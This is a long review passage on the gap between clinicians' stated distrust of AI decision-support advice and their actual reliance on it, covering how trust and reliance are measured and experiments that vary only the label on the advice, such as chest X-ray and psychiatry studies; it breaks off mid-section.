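# Clinicians who say they distrust AI advice but follow it: the evidence, how the gap is measured, and what it means for surveys

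## What it means to distrust AI advice and still follow it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis or a drug dose. Much recent research on it concerns tools that use artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers can ask clinicians what they think of this advice and record the decisions they make with it. Some clinicians rate AI advice poorly, or say they would not use it, and then decide much as the AI recommended. This mismatch is a perception-behaviour gap.

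Suppose an intensive care doctor examines a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse, and decides on 100 millilitres of intravenous fluid an hour. An AI then recommends 250. A researcher asks how much the doctor agrees with this recommendation on a scale from 1 to 5, and the doctor answers 2. When the researcher asks for a dose again, the doctor prescribes 200, two-thirds of the way from the original dose to the AI's.

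This doctor is an illustration, but Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, took 38 intensive care doctors through the same steps in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of the 228 trials after they saw the recommendation. An earlier experiment on a computer screen shows the contrast between words and doses for a whole group. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe for sepsis patients, sometimes with an AI suggestion and sometimes without. For the same patients, fluid doses with and without the suggestion differed by 90 millilitres an hour on average. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they were to use such a system,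 doctors in training gave an average answer of 2.55 out of 5, and senior doctors 2.16.

Those averages do not match each doctor's rating with that doctor's dose, and the 90 millilitres includes differences in either direction. The imaginary doctor could also be acting consistently. A doctor may think 250 millilitres is too much, but take it as a hint that 100 was too little and settle on 200.

### The kinds of advice at issue

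Some AI tools analyze images, marking features such as a suspicious area on a mammogram or a growth in the bowel during a colonoscopy. Others propose a diagnosis, estimate a patient's risk or recommend a dose. Chatbots built on large language models answer clinicians' questions in free text.

These forms of advice differ in how easily a clinician can check them. A radiologist can look again at the area the AI marked. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis alone. He offers this difference as an untested hypothesis for why AI has helped clinicians more in detection tasks than in open-ended diagnosis. Dose advice in sepsis is also hard to check because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient. Researchers can show that a recommendation changed a doctor's dose, but unless the dose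 is extreme, they cannot easily show that the change was for the worse.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Research that separates what people think of a machine from what they do with it usually starts from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 engineering psychology review by Lee and See. They drew on accidents and near-accidents in aviation, shipping and industry. In one case, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

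Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which in a clinic means how far the decision follows the advice. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and they connect the two through a series of steps taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. A person's information and experience produce beliefs about the machine, the beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill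 also affect what people do.

Their examples of broken links mostly concern people who trust a machine but do not use it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that a person may also have to rely on a system they do not trust highly.

Some researchers define trust differently. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, which is as influential as Lee and See's, treats trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, a conference paper that compares the two definitions, connects them by treating the intention as the result of weighing one's attitude against the risk one perceives. Other researchers use "demonstrated trust" to mean that a person took the advice. Under that usage, a clinician by definition cannot follow advice while distrusting it, so studying such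 clinicians requires separate measures of trust and reliance.

Clinical research increasingly distinguishes between trusting AI advice and following it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, treats three outcomes as separate: how clinicians feel about AI, whether they accept its recommendations, and how well they perform with it.

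### Four things a clinician may be asked

"Clinicians distrust the AI" can summarise answers to very different questions.

The broadest kind of distrust is about AI in general. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed 57 people who work in acute care, none of whom was judging an actual recommendation. Of these, 79% agreed that over-reliance on AI poses risks to patient outcomes, and 54% called AI "helpful but supplementary". Even these general views depended on the type of patient. Three-quarters expressed some trust in AI for stable patients on a ward, against 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care.

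Researchers can instead ask clinicians to rate one piece of advice, as Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did with diagnostic advice on chest X-rays in *Do as AI say*. Festor and colleagues asked doctors how far they agreed with each recommendation and whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. They asked both because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, also used ratings of individual recommendations, and its result comes closest to the imaginary doctor. Participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them. Those lower ratings were not necessarily low, though, and a nurse who gives a recommendation a middling score and then accepts it has not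 contradicted herself.

A third question is whether clinicians intend to use the tool. The low scores in the 2023 sepsis experiment measure this intention, and a clinician can have reasons for saying no that have little to do with the advice on the screen. When the same doctors considered using an AI system, they gave more weight to randomised trials than to observational evidence. It would be consistent for one of them to refuse an unproven tool for the hospital and still treat its number as information after seeing it.

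Finally, researchers may ask clinicians how the advice affected them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports on trainee radiologists who read mammograms, then saw an AI's output and could revise their readings. BI-RADS is the standard set of categories for breast-imaging findings and helps doctors decide what to do next. When the trainees changed a category, their stated reasons were split fairly evenly between three groups: the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, or they gave another or an unclear reason. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

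Answers like these depend on people knowing what influenced them, and they may not know. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 doctors looked in a simulated ward. They found no correlation between how useful the doctors said the AI's explanations were and how often the doctors looked at them. The sample is small, and a useful explanation may need only a glance, so this is only a reason to be cautious about such answers.

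One person's four answers can differ. Someone who worries about AI in general may like a particular recommendation, and someone who dislikes a recommendation may sincerely report that it made no difference. The most direct comparison is between a clinician's rating of one recommendation and the same clinician's decision on it. A mismatch between answer and decision means less when the question is less directly about that decision.

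### When following the advice is a mistake

Whether relying on AI advice does harm depends on whether the advice is right, so a clinician who distrusts good advice but follows it has probably helped the patient. Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. Both terms describe results, and researchers can apply them only where they know the right answer.

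Two tendencies may lead to over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rate advice lower, or use it less, because it comes from an algorithm. Over-reliance alone does not show automation bias, because a radiologist can check a wrong suggestion carefully and still be persuaded by it. Nor does under-reliance alone show algorithm aversion. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. The researchers offer algorithm aversion as a possible explanation, but doctors who prefer their own judgement might have ignored a colleague as well, and the 16% figure does not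 distinguish between these explanations.

One person can show both tendencies, marking advice down because it comes from an AI and then accepting it without checking.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in May 2023, found that wrong advice can strongly sway even experienced radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, though no real AI was involved. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair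 Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said the effect on inexperienced radiologists was expected but the effect on the experts was surprising.

The drop compares mammograms that came with a right suggestion to mammograms that came with a wrong one, so it combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. It does not show how the same radiologists would have scored with no suggestion at all. Only five of them were in the very experienced group. Sánchez adds that no patient's care depended on the readings and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than tools in clinical use make. The high error rate could have made the drop larger or smaller, since frequent errors also give readers more chances to become suspicious. The experiment is good evidence that experience does not make a radiologist immune to wrong suggestions, but it does not show a perception-behaviour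 gap, because a radiologist who followed a wrong suggestion may have trusted the system completely.

### Why the gap matters

Many plans for using clinical AI safely depend on a person to catch its errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that automation bias can weaken clinicians' ability to oversee AI. A hospital that surveys its staff before buying a tool and finds them wary may feel reassured that they will catch errors. If wary clinicians follow wrong advice about as often as enthusiastic ones, that reassurance is false and may lead the hospital to leave out other checks.

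Regulators face a similar problem. In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision support software from medical-device law, on several conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, according to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so image-reading tools do not qualify. It must also be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely primarily on the recommendation, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*. This second condition concerns the software's intended purpose, and a survey of clinicians' attitudes cannot show whether they actually carry out the review. The Food and Drug Administration, which applies the law, has warned that automation bias can lead clinicians to over-rely on software, especially when time is short, as AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the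 Regulator* notes.

Clinicians' doubts can still lead them to reject AI advice. In the simulated ward, the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones. But Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice in how far the doctors moved their own doses towards the AI's. The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, and they accept that this may have made the unsafe advice easier to stop.

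## How stated trust and actual reliance are measured and compared

To find a perception-behaviour gap, researchers have to measure both what clinicians think of AI advice and how far their decisions follow it. They can measure each in several ways, and their choice of measures can create the appearance of a gap or hide a real one.

### Questionnaires about trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements about a system. The most common questionnaire for automated systems is a 12-statement checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, with items such as "I can trust the system" and "I am wary of the system". Many researchers write their own questions instead, and some ask only a single question about whether the person trusted the system. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) reviewed this practice in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance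 in (X)AI* and warned against it. A single question saves time but is usually less reliable than several, and nobody has checked whether the home-made questions measure trust. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already noted in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* that many papers did not publish their questions. Differences in wording may therefore explain why two studies report different levels of trust.

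Five of the checklist's statements express distrust. Researchers usually reverse the scores on those five and add them to the rest, which treats distrust as a lack of trust. Visser and colleagues object that a person can both trust and distrust a tool. Someone who expects a tool to be useful and also expects it to make harmful mistakes may take its advice while watching it closely. Suppose a wary doctor of this kind answers 6 out of 7 to every statement, while an indifferent doctor answers 4 to every statement. After the reversal, the wary doctor averages 4.3 and the indifferent one 4.0, so their scores are close despite their different attitudes. The combined score also hides that the wary doctor could follow the AI without being inconsistent.

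When researchers ask about trust also affects what they learn. Before the task, they can only learn what people expect of the AI. If they ask after each recommendation, they can match each answer with a decision, but the answer and the decision may influence each other. A doctor who has just given a recommended dose a low rating may feel bound to resist it, and one who has just followed it may feel bound to rate it highly. If researchers wait until the end, they get a summary of the whole experience, which may depend heavily on one memorable error. Trust also rises and falls as people use a system, so a score from one moment may not describe another.

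### Agreement rate and switch rate

Reliance is hard to measure because a clinician's decision can match the AI's advice even if the advice didn't influence it. A hypothetical radiologist checks 40 X-rays for fractures. For each one, the radiologist answers yes or no, then sees an AI's answer and may change their own.

| First answer and AI advice | X-rays | What the radiologist does next |
|---|---|---|
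| Both right | 27 | Keeps the answer |
| Both wrong | 3 | Keeps the answer |
| Radiologist wrong, AI right | 6 | Switches on 3 |
| Radiologist right, AI wrong | 4 | Switches on 3 |

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Here the radiologist agreed with the AI from the start on 30 of the 40 X-rays and switched to its answer on six more, so the agreement rate is 36 out of 40, or 90%. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the clinician changes to the AI's answer. Here it is six out of ten, or 60%. Some studies, such as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), report both.

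If the radiologist had never looked at the AI's answers, the agreement rate would still have been 75%. A researcher who recorded only the final decisions would see 90% agreement and could not tell how much of it the AI had caused. Agreement therefore overstates reliance, especially when clinician and AI are both accurate, because they would usually agree anyway. A researcher without the clinicians' first answers can still compare their final decisions with those of a similar group who worked without the AI. This comparison shows the AI's average effect but not which clinicians changed their minds.

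A study's findings can depend on whether it measures the switch rate or the agreement rate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had online workers predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. In one comparison, nine workers saw only the AI's prediction, nine also saw how confident the AI was, and nine saw the prediction with an explanation. The switch rate differed significantly between these groups, but the agreement rate, calculated from the same answers, did not. Zhang and colleagues consider the switch rate the stricter measure because it leaves out cases in which the worker's own prediction already matched the AI's.

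Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's may itself change their behaviour. Lai and colleagues observe that it makes people think harder about their own decision instead of relying on the AI's. Where a hospital displays the AI's marks from the start, clinicians may therefore rely on them more than an experiment's switch rate suggests.

### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, such as a dose or a probability, researchers can measure how far it moved:

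weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A doctor who first chooses 100 millilitres an hour, sees advice of 200 and settles on 160 has moved 60 of the 100 millilitres towards it, which gives 0.6. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in the appendix to their review, which would give 1.7 here.)

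The measure works poorly when the first estimate is close to the advice. A doctor who goes from 190 to 210 on advice of 200 scores 2, though the dose hardly changed, and a doctor whose first dose equals the advice has no score. A group average of 0.5 could mean either that every doctor moved halfway to the advice or that half adopted it and the rest ignored it. Some doctors would also have changed the dose on a second look anyway. To find out how many, researchers would need a comparison group that answers twice without advice.

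### Right advice and wrong advice

None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two scores that do:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong

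A person who always recognised good and bad advice would score 1 on both measures. The invented radiologist scores 3/6, or 0.5, on relative AI reliance, and 1/4, or 0.25, on relative self-reliance, having resisted only one of four wrong suggestions. The radiologist's accuracy is 31 out of 40 both before and after seeing the AI's advice, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would miss that the radiologist changed six answers, three for the better and three for the worse.

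Both scores leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in those cases whether people relied on the AI or on themselves, and later experiments such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also exclude them. An older approach counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. By that count, the radiologist over-relied on six of the seven X-rays the AI got wrong, or 86%, but had made the same mistake on three of those six before seeing the advice.

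The newer scores have weaknesses too. They use few of the cases, only ten of the radiologist's 40, so one changed answer moves relative self-reliance by 25 percentage points. Researchers can get more usable cases by adding seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong advice, but then the AI errs unrealistically often, as in the mammography experiment. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the clinician and the AI can be wrong in different ways, and neither score counts a switch from one wrong diagnosis to another.

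A low score on relative self-reliance is also not always a sign of poor judgement. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI is more accurate than the person on average, and its errors are random and impossible to spot, the person does best by always following it. That policy scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, go further and argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis.

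In a review published in April 2026, Raees and Papangelis examined 22 studies and found no agreed standard for measuring reliance. Ten studies took the older approach to over-reliance and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' scores. The other two classified every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, including cases where the first answer matched the advice, by whether relying on the AI helped or harmed. Almost all the studies collected a first answer before showing the advice, which gave them a good basis for measuring reliance. But only nine also measured trust, so the other 13 could not have detected a gap between trust and reliance. Five of the nine used a trust-in-automation measure, and the same two researchers co-wrote all five.

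Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people, often on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews or identifying birds. Clinicians are trained for their work and responsible for the result, so they may behave differently. Researchers have mostly developed the measures for questions with a known right answer and advice that a person either accepts or rejects, so the measures fit some clinical tools better than others. A chatbot's long reply to a clinical question often meets neither condition, because the question may have no known right answer and a doctor may use one sentence of the reply and ignore the rest.

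### Rankings and eye movements

Some studies report reliance as a behaviour without observing any decision. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) reports how three physicians judged AI answers to 315 cases, mostly from examinations and textbooks. The answers came from three systems: OpenAI's o3 model with tools such as literature search, the same model without the tools, and the older GPT-4o. The physicians ranked the three answers to each case by how willing they would be to adopt them, and the paper treats this ranking as "behavioral reliance". Because the physicians never gave their own answers, the ranking cannot show whether an AI would have changed them.

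The paper reports a correlation of 0.608 between preferring the tool-using model's reasoning and ranking its answer highly. Both measures are opinions, so the correlation doesn't show that trust and behaviour go together. The paper also reports over-reliance of 23.9%, the share of the model's wrong answers that a physician ranked first. Physicians had to rank one of the three answers first in every case, so they could have put a wrong answer there because the other two were worse.

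Eye-tracking measures behaviour by recording where doctors look. Two doctors who both accept a recommended dose have the same weight of advice, even if one studied the patient's chart first and the other hardly glanced at it. Eye-tracking can show that difference, which can help to detect automation bias where final decisions alone cannot establish it. The records need careful interpretation, though, as with the 19 doctors in the simulated ward.

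### Three tests of a gap

Researchers who have measured both trust and reliance can compare groups, correlate the two measures across people, or compare a person's rating of a recommendation with that person's decision on it. These tests support different conclusions.

Group averages are the easiest to misread. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors rate an AI 1 out of 5 and ignore its advice, while the other 40 rate it 5 out of 5 and adopt its advice in full. Every doctor has acted in line with their own rating. But the average rating is 2.6 and the average weight of advice is 0.4, which makes it look as though doctors with a low opinion of the AI moved 40% of the way towards its advice. The averages from the 2023 sepsis experiment don't rule out a similar split.

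Comparing groups is much more informative when people are randomly assigned to them. Researchers can give two such groups the same advice, telling one that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague. If the AI group rates the advice lower but follows it just as far, the label has changed opinions without a matching change in decisions. The researchers would still not know whether the people who rated the advice lower were the ones who followed it. They would also need enough data to show that reliance was equal. Suppose the weight of advice is 0.45 in the AI group and 0.50 in the other, with a margin of error of 0.10 on the difference. The difference is not statistically significant, but the label could still have cut reliance by as much as 0.15.

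A correlation across people shows whether those who trust the AI more also follow it more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026), people's stated reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they took its advice, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behavior. Their answers had some predictive value, but predictions about which individuals would follow the AI would often be wrong if based on those answers.

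Stated trust and reliance can also be highly correlated despite a gap between them. If three doctors rate an AI's advice 1, 2 and 3 out of 5 and have weights of advice of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the correlation is perfect. Yet all three moved most of the way towards advice that none of them rated above the middle of the scale. A correlation across people also doesn't show how one person behaves from case to case. Outside AI, *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations* compared error rates on two tests of mental control and found that they correlated much more strongly between people than within the same person from one occasion to the next. Similarly, clinicians who trust AI more than their colleagues do might follow it more often overall without being more likely to follow the particular recommendations they rate highly.

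To show directly that a clinician rated advice poorly but followed it anyway, researchers must compare that person's rating and behaviour on the same case. They need the clinician's first answer, rating of the recommendation and final answer. They should also decide in advance what counts as a mismatch, for example a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 with a weight of advice of at least 0.5. Some mismatches will result from careless answers, but carelessness should also produce the opposite mismatch, in which a clinician rates a recommendation highly and then ignores it. If the first kind of mismatch is much more common than the second, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation. Even then, the clinician may have had a sensible reason, such as taking a poor recommendation as a hint.

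### Why a weak correlation can mislead

A correlation near zero between trust and reliance looks like strong evidence that what clinicians say has little to do with what they do. It can also come from poor measurement. A measure's reliability (a different idea from reliance) runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, with the rest due to chance. Chance variation in either measure shrinks the correlation between them:

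expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5, the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.3. The expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.26. With 40 clinicians, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the study would more likely than not find no significant relationship despite the substantial true correlation.

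A reliability as low as 0.3 is plausible for a switch rate, because a clinician who sees eight cases may disagree with the AI on only two, and the switch rate can then only be 0, 50% or 100%. By a standard formula, four times as many cases would raise the reliability to about 0.63 and the expected correlation to about 0.38.

Self-reports and behaviour also correlate weakly in other areas of psychology. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which questionnaires about self-control correlated at only 0.10, on average, with laboratory tasks meant to draw on it. Researchers have attributed this to low reliability, mainly that of the tasks. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* describes a likely cause, which is that psychologists design many laboratory tasks to produce a strong effect in nearly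 everyone, leaving few stable differences between people to correlate with other measures. Similarly, an experiment in which wrong AI advice sways almost every clinician shows clearly that the advice has influence, but is poorly suited to showing whether sceptics resist it better.

Poor reliability does not explain every mismatch. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports another explanation, which is that questionnaires ask how people typically behave, while tasks record their best performance on one occasion. A clinician who says "I don't rely on AI" may likewise be describing ordinary working days, which a simulated case on a screen only partly resembles. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* found that people who said they were good at monitoring their own thinking tended to do worse on tests of it.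 The questionnaire's items were consistent with one another, scoring 0.86 out of 1. Chance variation can weaken a positive correlation, but it does not make it consistently negative.

If researchers report both reliabilities, readers can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the example, 0.26 divided by 0.52 gives 0.5. But this correction also widens the margin of error. With 40 clinicians, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.53 before the correction and from about −0.1 to 1 after it.

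## Experiments that change only the label on the advice

These experiments randomly assign clinicians to see the same advice under different source labels. Because the advice is the same, the clinicians' attitude to its source cannot be confused with their opinion of its quality. The experiments do not require a real AI, since the clinicians are responding to the idea of one.

### Chest X-rays and two invented advisers

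Gaube and colleagues ran their 2021 experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. All worked in the United States or Canada, and most were under 35.

Each physician diagnosed eight patients online, using a chest X-ray, a short case history and advice consisting of findings and a main diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice. Some physicians read at the start that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing on a par with experts in the field. Each physician received six right diagnoses and two wrong ones, with the wrong ones assigned to cases at random.

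For every case, the physicians answered four questions about the advice on a scale from 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The average of the four answers was their rating. They also accepted the suggested diagnosis, accepted it with a slight change, or rejected it and typed in their own.

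Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when they believed it came from an AI. Among the other physicians, the difference was 0.22 points, which was not statistically significant. Both groups also rated wrong advice lower than right advice, radiologists by one point and the others by 0.4.

Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other physicians' was about 38 points higher. But the label had no significant effect on accuracy in either group. Gaube and colleagues concluded that the radiologists' stated aversion to AI advice did not affect how much they relied on it, and added that such a discrepancy could complicate the evaluation of AI systems.

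### How much the X-ray experiment shows

The finding about ratings is fairly solid for radiologists, but the finding about decisions is weaker because it is based on a failure to detect an effect.

For radiologists, the estimated effect of the label on the odds of a correct diagnosis was 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.24. That is an odds ratio of about 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.9 to 2.2, which is compatible with no effect and also with a large one. For example, if radiologists who saw one label got half of a set of cases right, the interval would allow those who saw the other label to get anywhere from 46% to 69% right.

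It is unclear which label the 0.32 favours. Physicians rated right advice higher and made better diagnoses with it, yet the coefficient for advice accuracy is negative in the published analysis of ratings and positive in the analysis of diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues therefore seem to have coded accuracy in opposite ways in the two analyses, and may have done the same with the label. The 0.32 may also apply only to wrong advice, because the model has a separate term for how the label's effect differs between right and wrong advice.

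The other physicians' coefficient was nearly identical, at 0.31 with a standard error of 0.18. If the coding was the same for both groups, a weighted average of the two results gives an odds ratio of about 1.4, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.8 that excludes 1, the value for no effect. Gaube and colleagues had registered a plan to analyse the groups separately, so this pooled figure is only suggestive. Still, the two non-significant results do not confirm that the label made no difference.

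Diagnostic accuracy is also an imperfect measure of reliance. In this experiment, a physician scored a correct diagnosis by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. If the AI label made physicians more reluctant to accept any advice, they might accept right advice 80% of the time instead of 90%, and wrong advice 40% of the time instead of 50%. Over six right and two wrong pieces of advice, their acceptance rate would fall from 80% to 70%, but their accuracy would fall only from 80% to 75%, because they would also reject more wrong advice. The estimated difference in the label's effect between right and wrong advice would reflect this pattern. It was not significant in either group, but its margin of error was wide.

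It is also unclear whether radiologists reacted to the AI label more strongly than less specialised physicians did. The label lowered the average rating by 0.53 points among radiologists and 0.22 among the other physicians, but the difference between those two drops could be due to chance. The experiment does show that radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI.

### No individual shown to distrust and follow

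Gaube and colleagues showed each physician only one label because people who saw both might have adjusted their ratings to fit their views on AI. We therefore can't know how a particular radiologist who saw the AI label would have rated the same advice from Dr. Johnson. As with the averages in the 2023 sepsis experiment, the radiologists whose ratings lowered the AI's average may not have been the ones who accepted its diagnoses.

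The physicians also had no chance to give a diagnosis before they saw the advice, and no group worked without advice. The share of diagnoses they accepted is therefore an agreement rate, which includes some diagnoses they would have reached without the advice. This matters most for the wrong advice, because some cases tested known weak points in reading chest X-rays, such as abnormalities hidden behind the heart or at the tips of the lungs. A physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis in such a case might have missed the abnormality without advice too.

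Gaube and colleagues classified individual physicians as susceptible if they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and as critical if they never did. Among radiologists, 27.5% were susceptible and 28.3% were critical. Luck alone could produce this split without there being two distinct types of doctor, because each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of misdiagnosing each case, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right. The same calculation fits the results for the other physicians, who were wrong on about 62% of these cases.

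| Cases with wrong advice that the physician misdiagnosed | Radiologists | Expected if all had a 50% error rate | Other physicians | Expected if all had a 62% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27.5% | 25% | 41.7% | 39% |
| One | 44.2% | 50% | 40.9% | 47% |
| Neither | 28.3% | 25% | 17.3% | 14% |

Both groups have slightly more physicians at the extremes than a uniform error rate predicts, so some physicians may be more susceptible than others. But deviations of this size are common by chance, and it would take many more cases per physician to know whether the difference is real. Gaube and colleagues found that none of the characteristics they measured, such as experience and attitude to AI, predicted who was susceptible, which is what one would expect if the classification was mostly luck.

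They offered three possible explanations for the mismatch between ratings and decisions. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, the ratings may not have reflected what the physicians thought, or something else, such as a wish to give a socially acceptable response, may have distorted the answers. The wording of the questions suggests another possibility. Two of the four questions were about the source of the advice rather than the findings, so a radiologist could agree that this patient had a broken rib but have little wish to consult CHEST-AI again. That radiologist would lower the AI's average rating and accept its diagnosis without contradiction.

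### The same labels on advice that is always right

The paper *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which Gaube, Suresh and colleagues published in 2023, reports a repeat of the experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency physicians. The team used the same materials and the same two labels but only correct advice. In half of each physician's cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The team could analyse only six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to point to, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

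This time radiologists did not mark the AI down. They rated its advice 0.02 points higher than the human's, and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. Neither difference was close to significant. (The paper's abstract has physicians rating AI advice higher than human advice, which its own analysis does not support.)

The label did seem to affect decisions. With both groups combined and no arrows on the advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high when the advice carried the AI label (odds ratio 2.1, interval 1.2 to 3.6). All the advice was right, so a correct diagnosis meant accepting it, and physicians accepted advice labeled as AI more often. With arrows, the same analysis implies an odds ratio of about 1.2, although the difference between the two ratios could be chance. Within each group alone, the label's effect was 3 to 4 percentage points and not significant.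 Radiologists also felt more confident in their diagnoses when they thought an AI had advised them.

In the 2021 experiment, the label changed radiologists' ratings without a detectable change in their diagnoses. The 2023 experiment had nearly the opposite result, with a detectable change in diagnoses but not in ratings. Both results are consistent with a label being able to affect opinions and decisions separately. Only the 2021 result looks like distrust combined with reliance, and it did not appear again in the 2023 experiment.

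Gaube and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes explain the difference in ratings. They compared ratings of correct advice without arrows, the only kind of advice used in both experiments. The average rating for the AI was 4.96 in 2021, when physicians also saw it err, and 5.28 in 2023, when it never did. The ratings for the human adviser were 5.28 and 5.26. This pattern would fit earlier research in which people forgave an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. However, the two experiments involved different physicians, who were not randomly assigned to one or the other, so something else could have changed between 2021 and 2023. The team found that differences in attitude to AI and self-reported knowledge of it did not explain the result.

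The "distrust" reported in 2021 was mild. Physicians rated the AI's correct advice 4.96 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, almost a point above the midpoint, and rated a colleague's slightly higher. The average covers both kinds of physician, so radiologists alone may have been harsher. Since physicians overall rated the advice fairly well, their accepting it needs no special explanation.

### Psychiatrists judging an AI and a colleague

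*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) found that psychiatrists also rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The 83 participants, most of them still in training, read notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression and social anxiety. After each note, they saw a short summary and a treatment recommendation. One group believed that an AI had produced these, and the other believed that the patient's own psychiatrist had written them.

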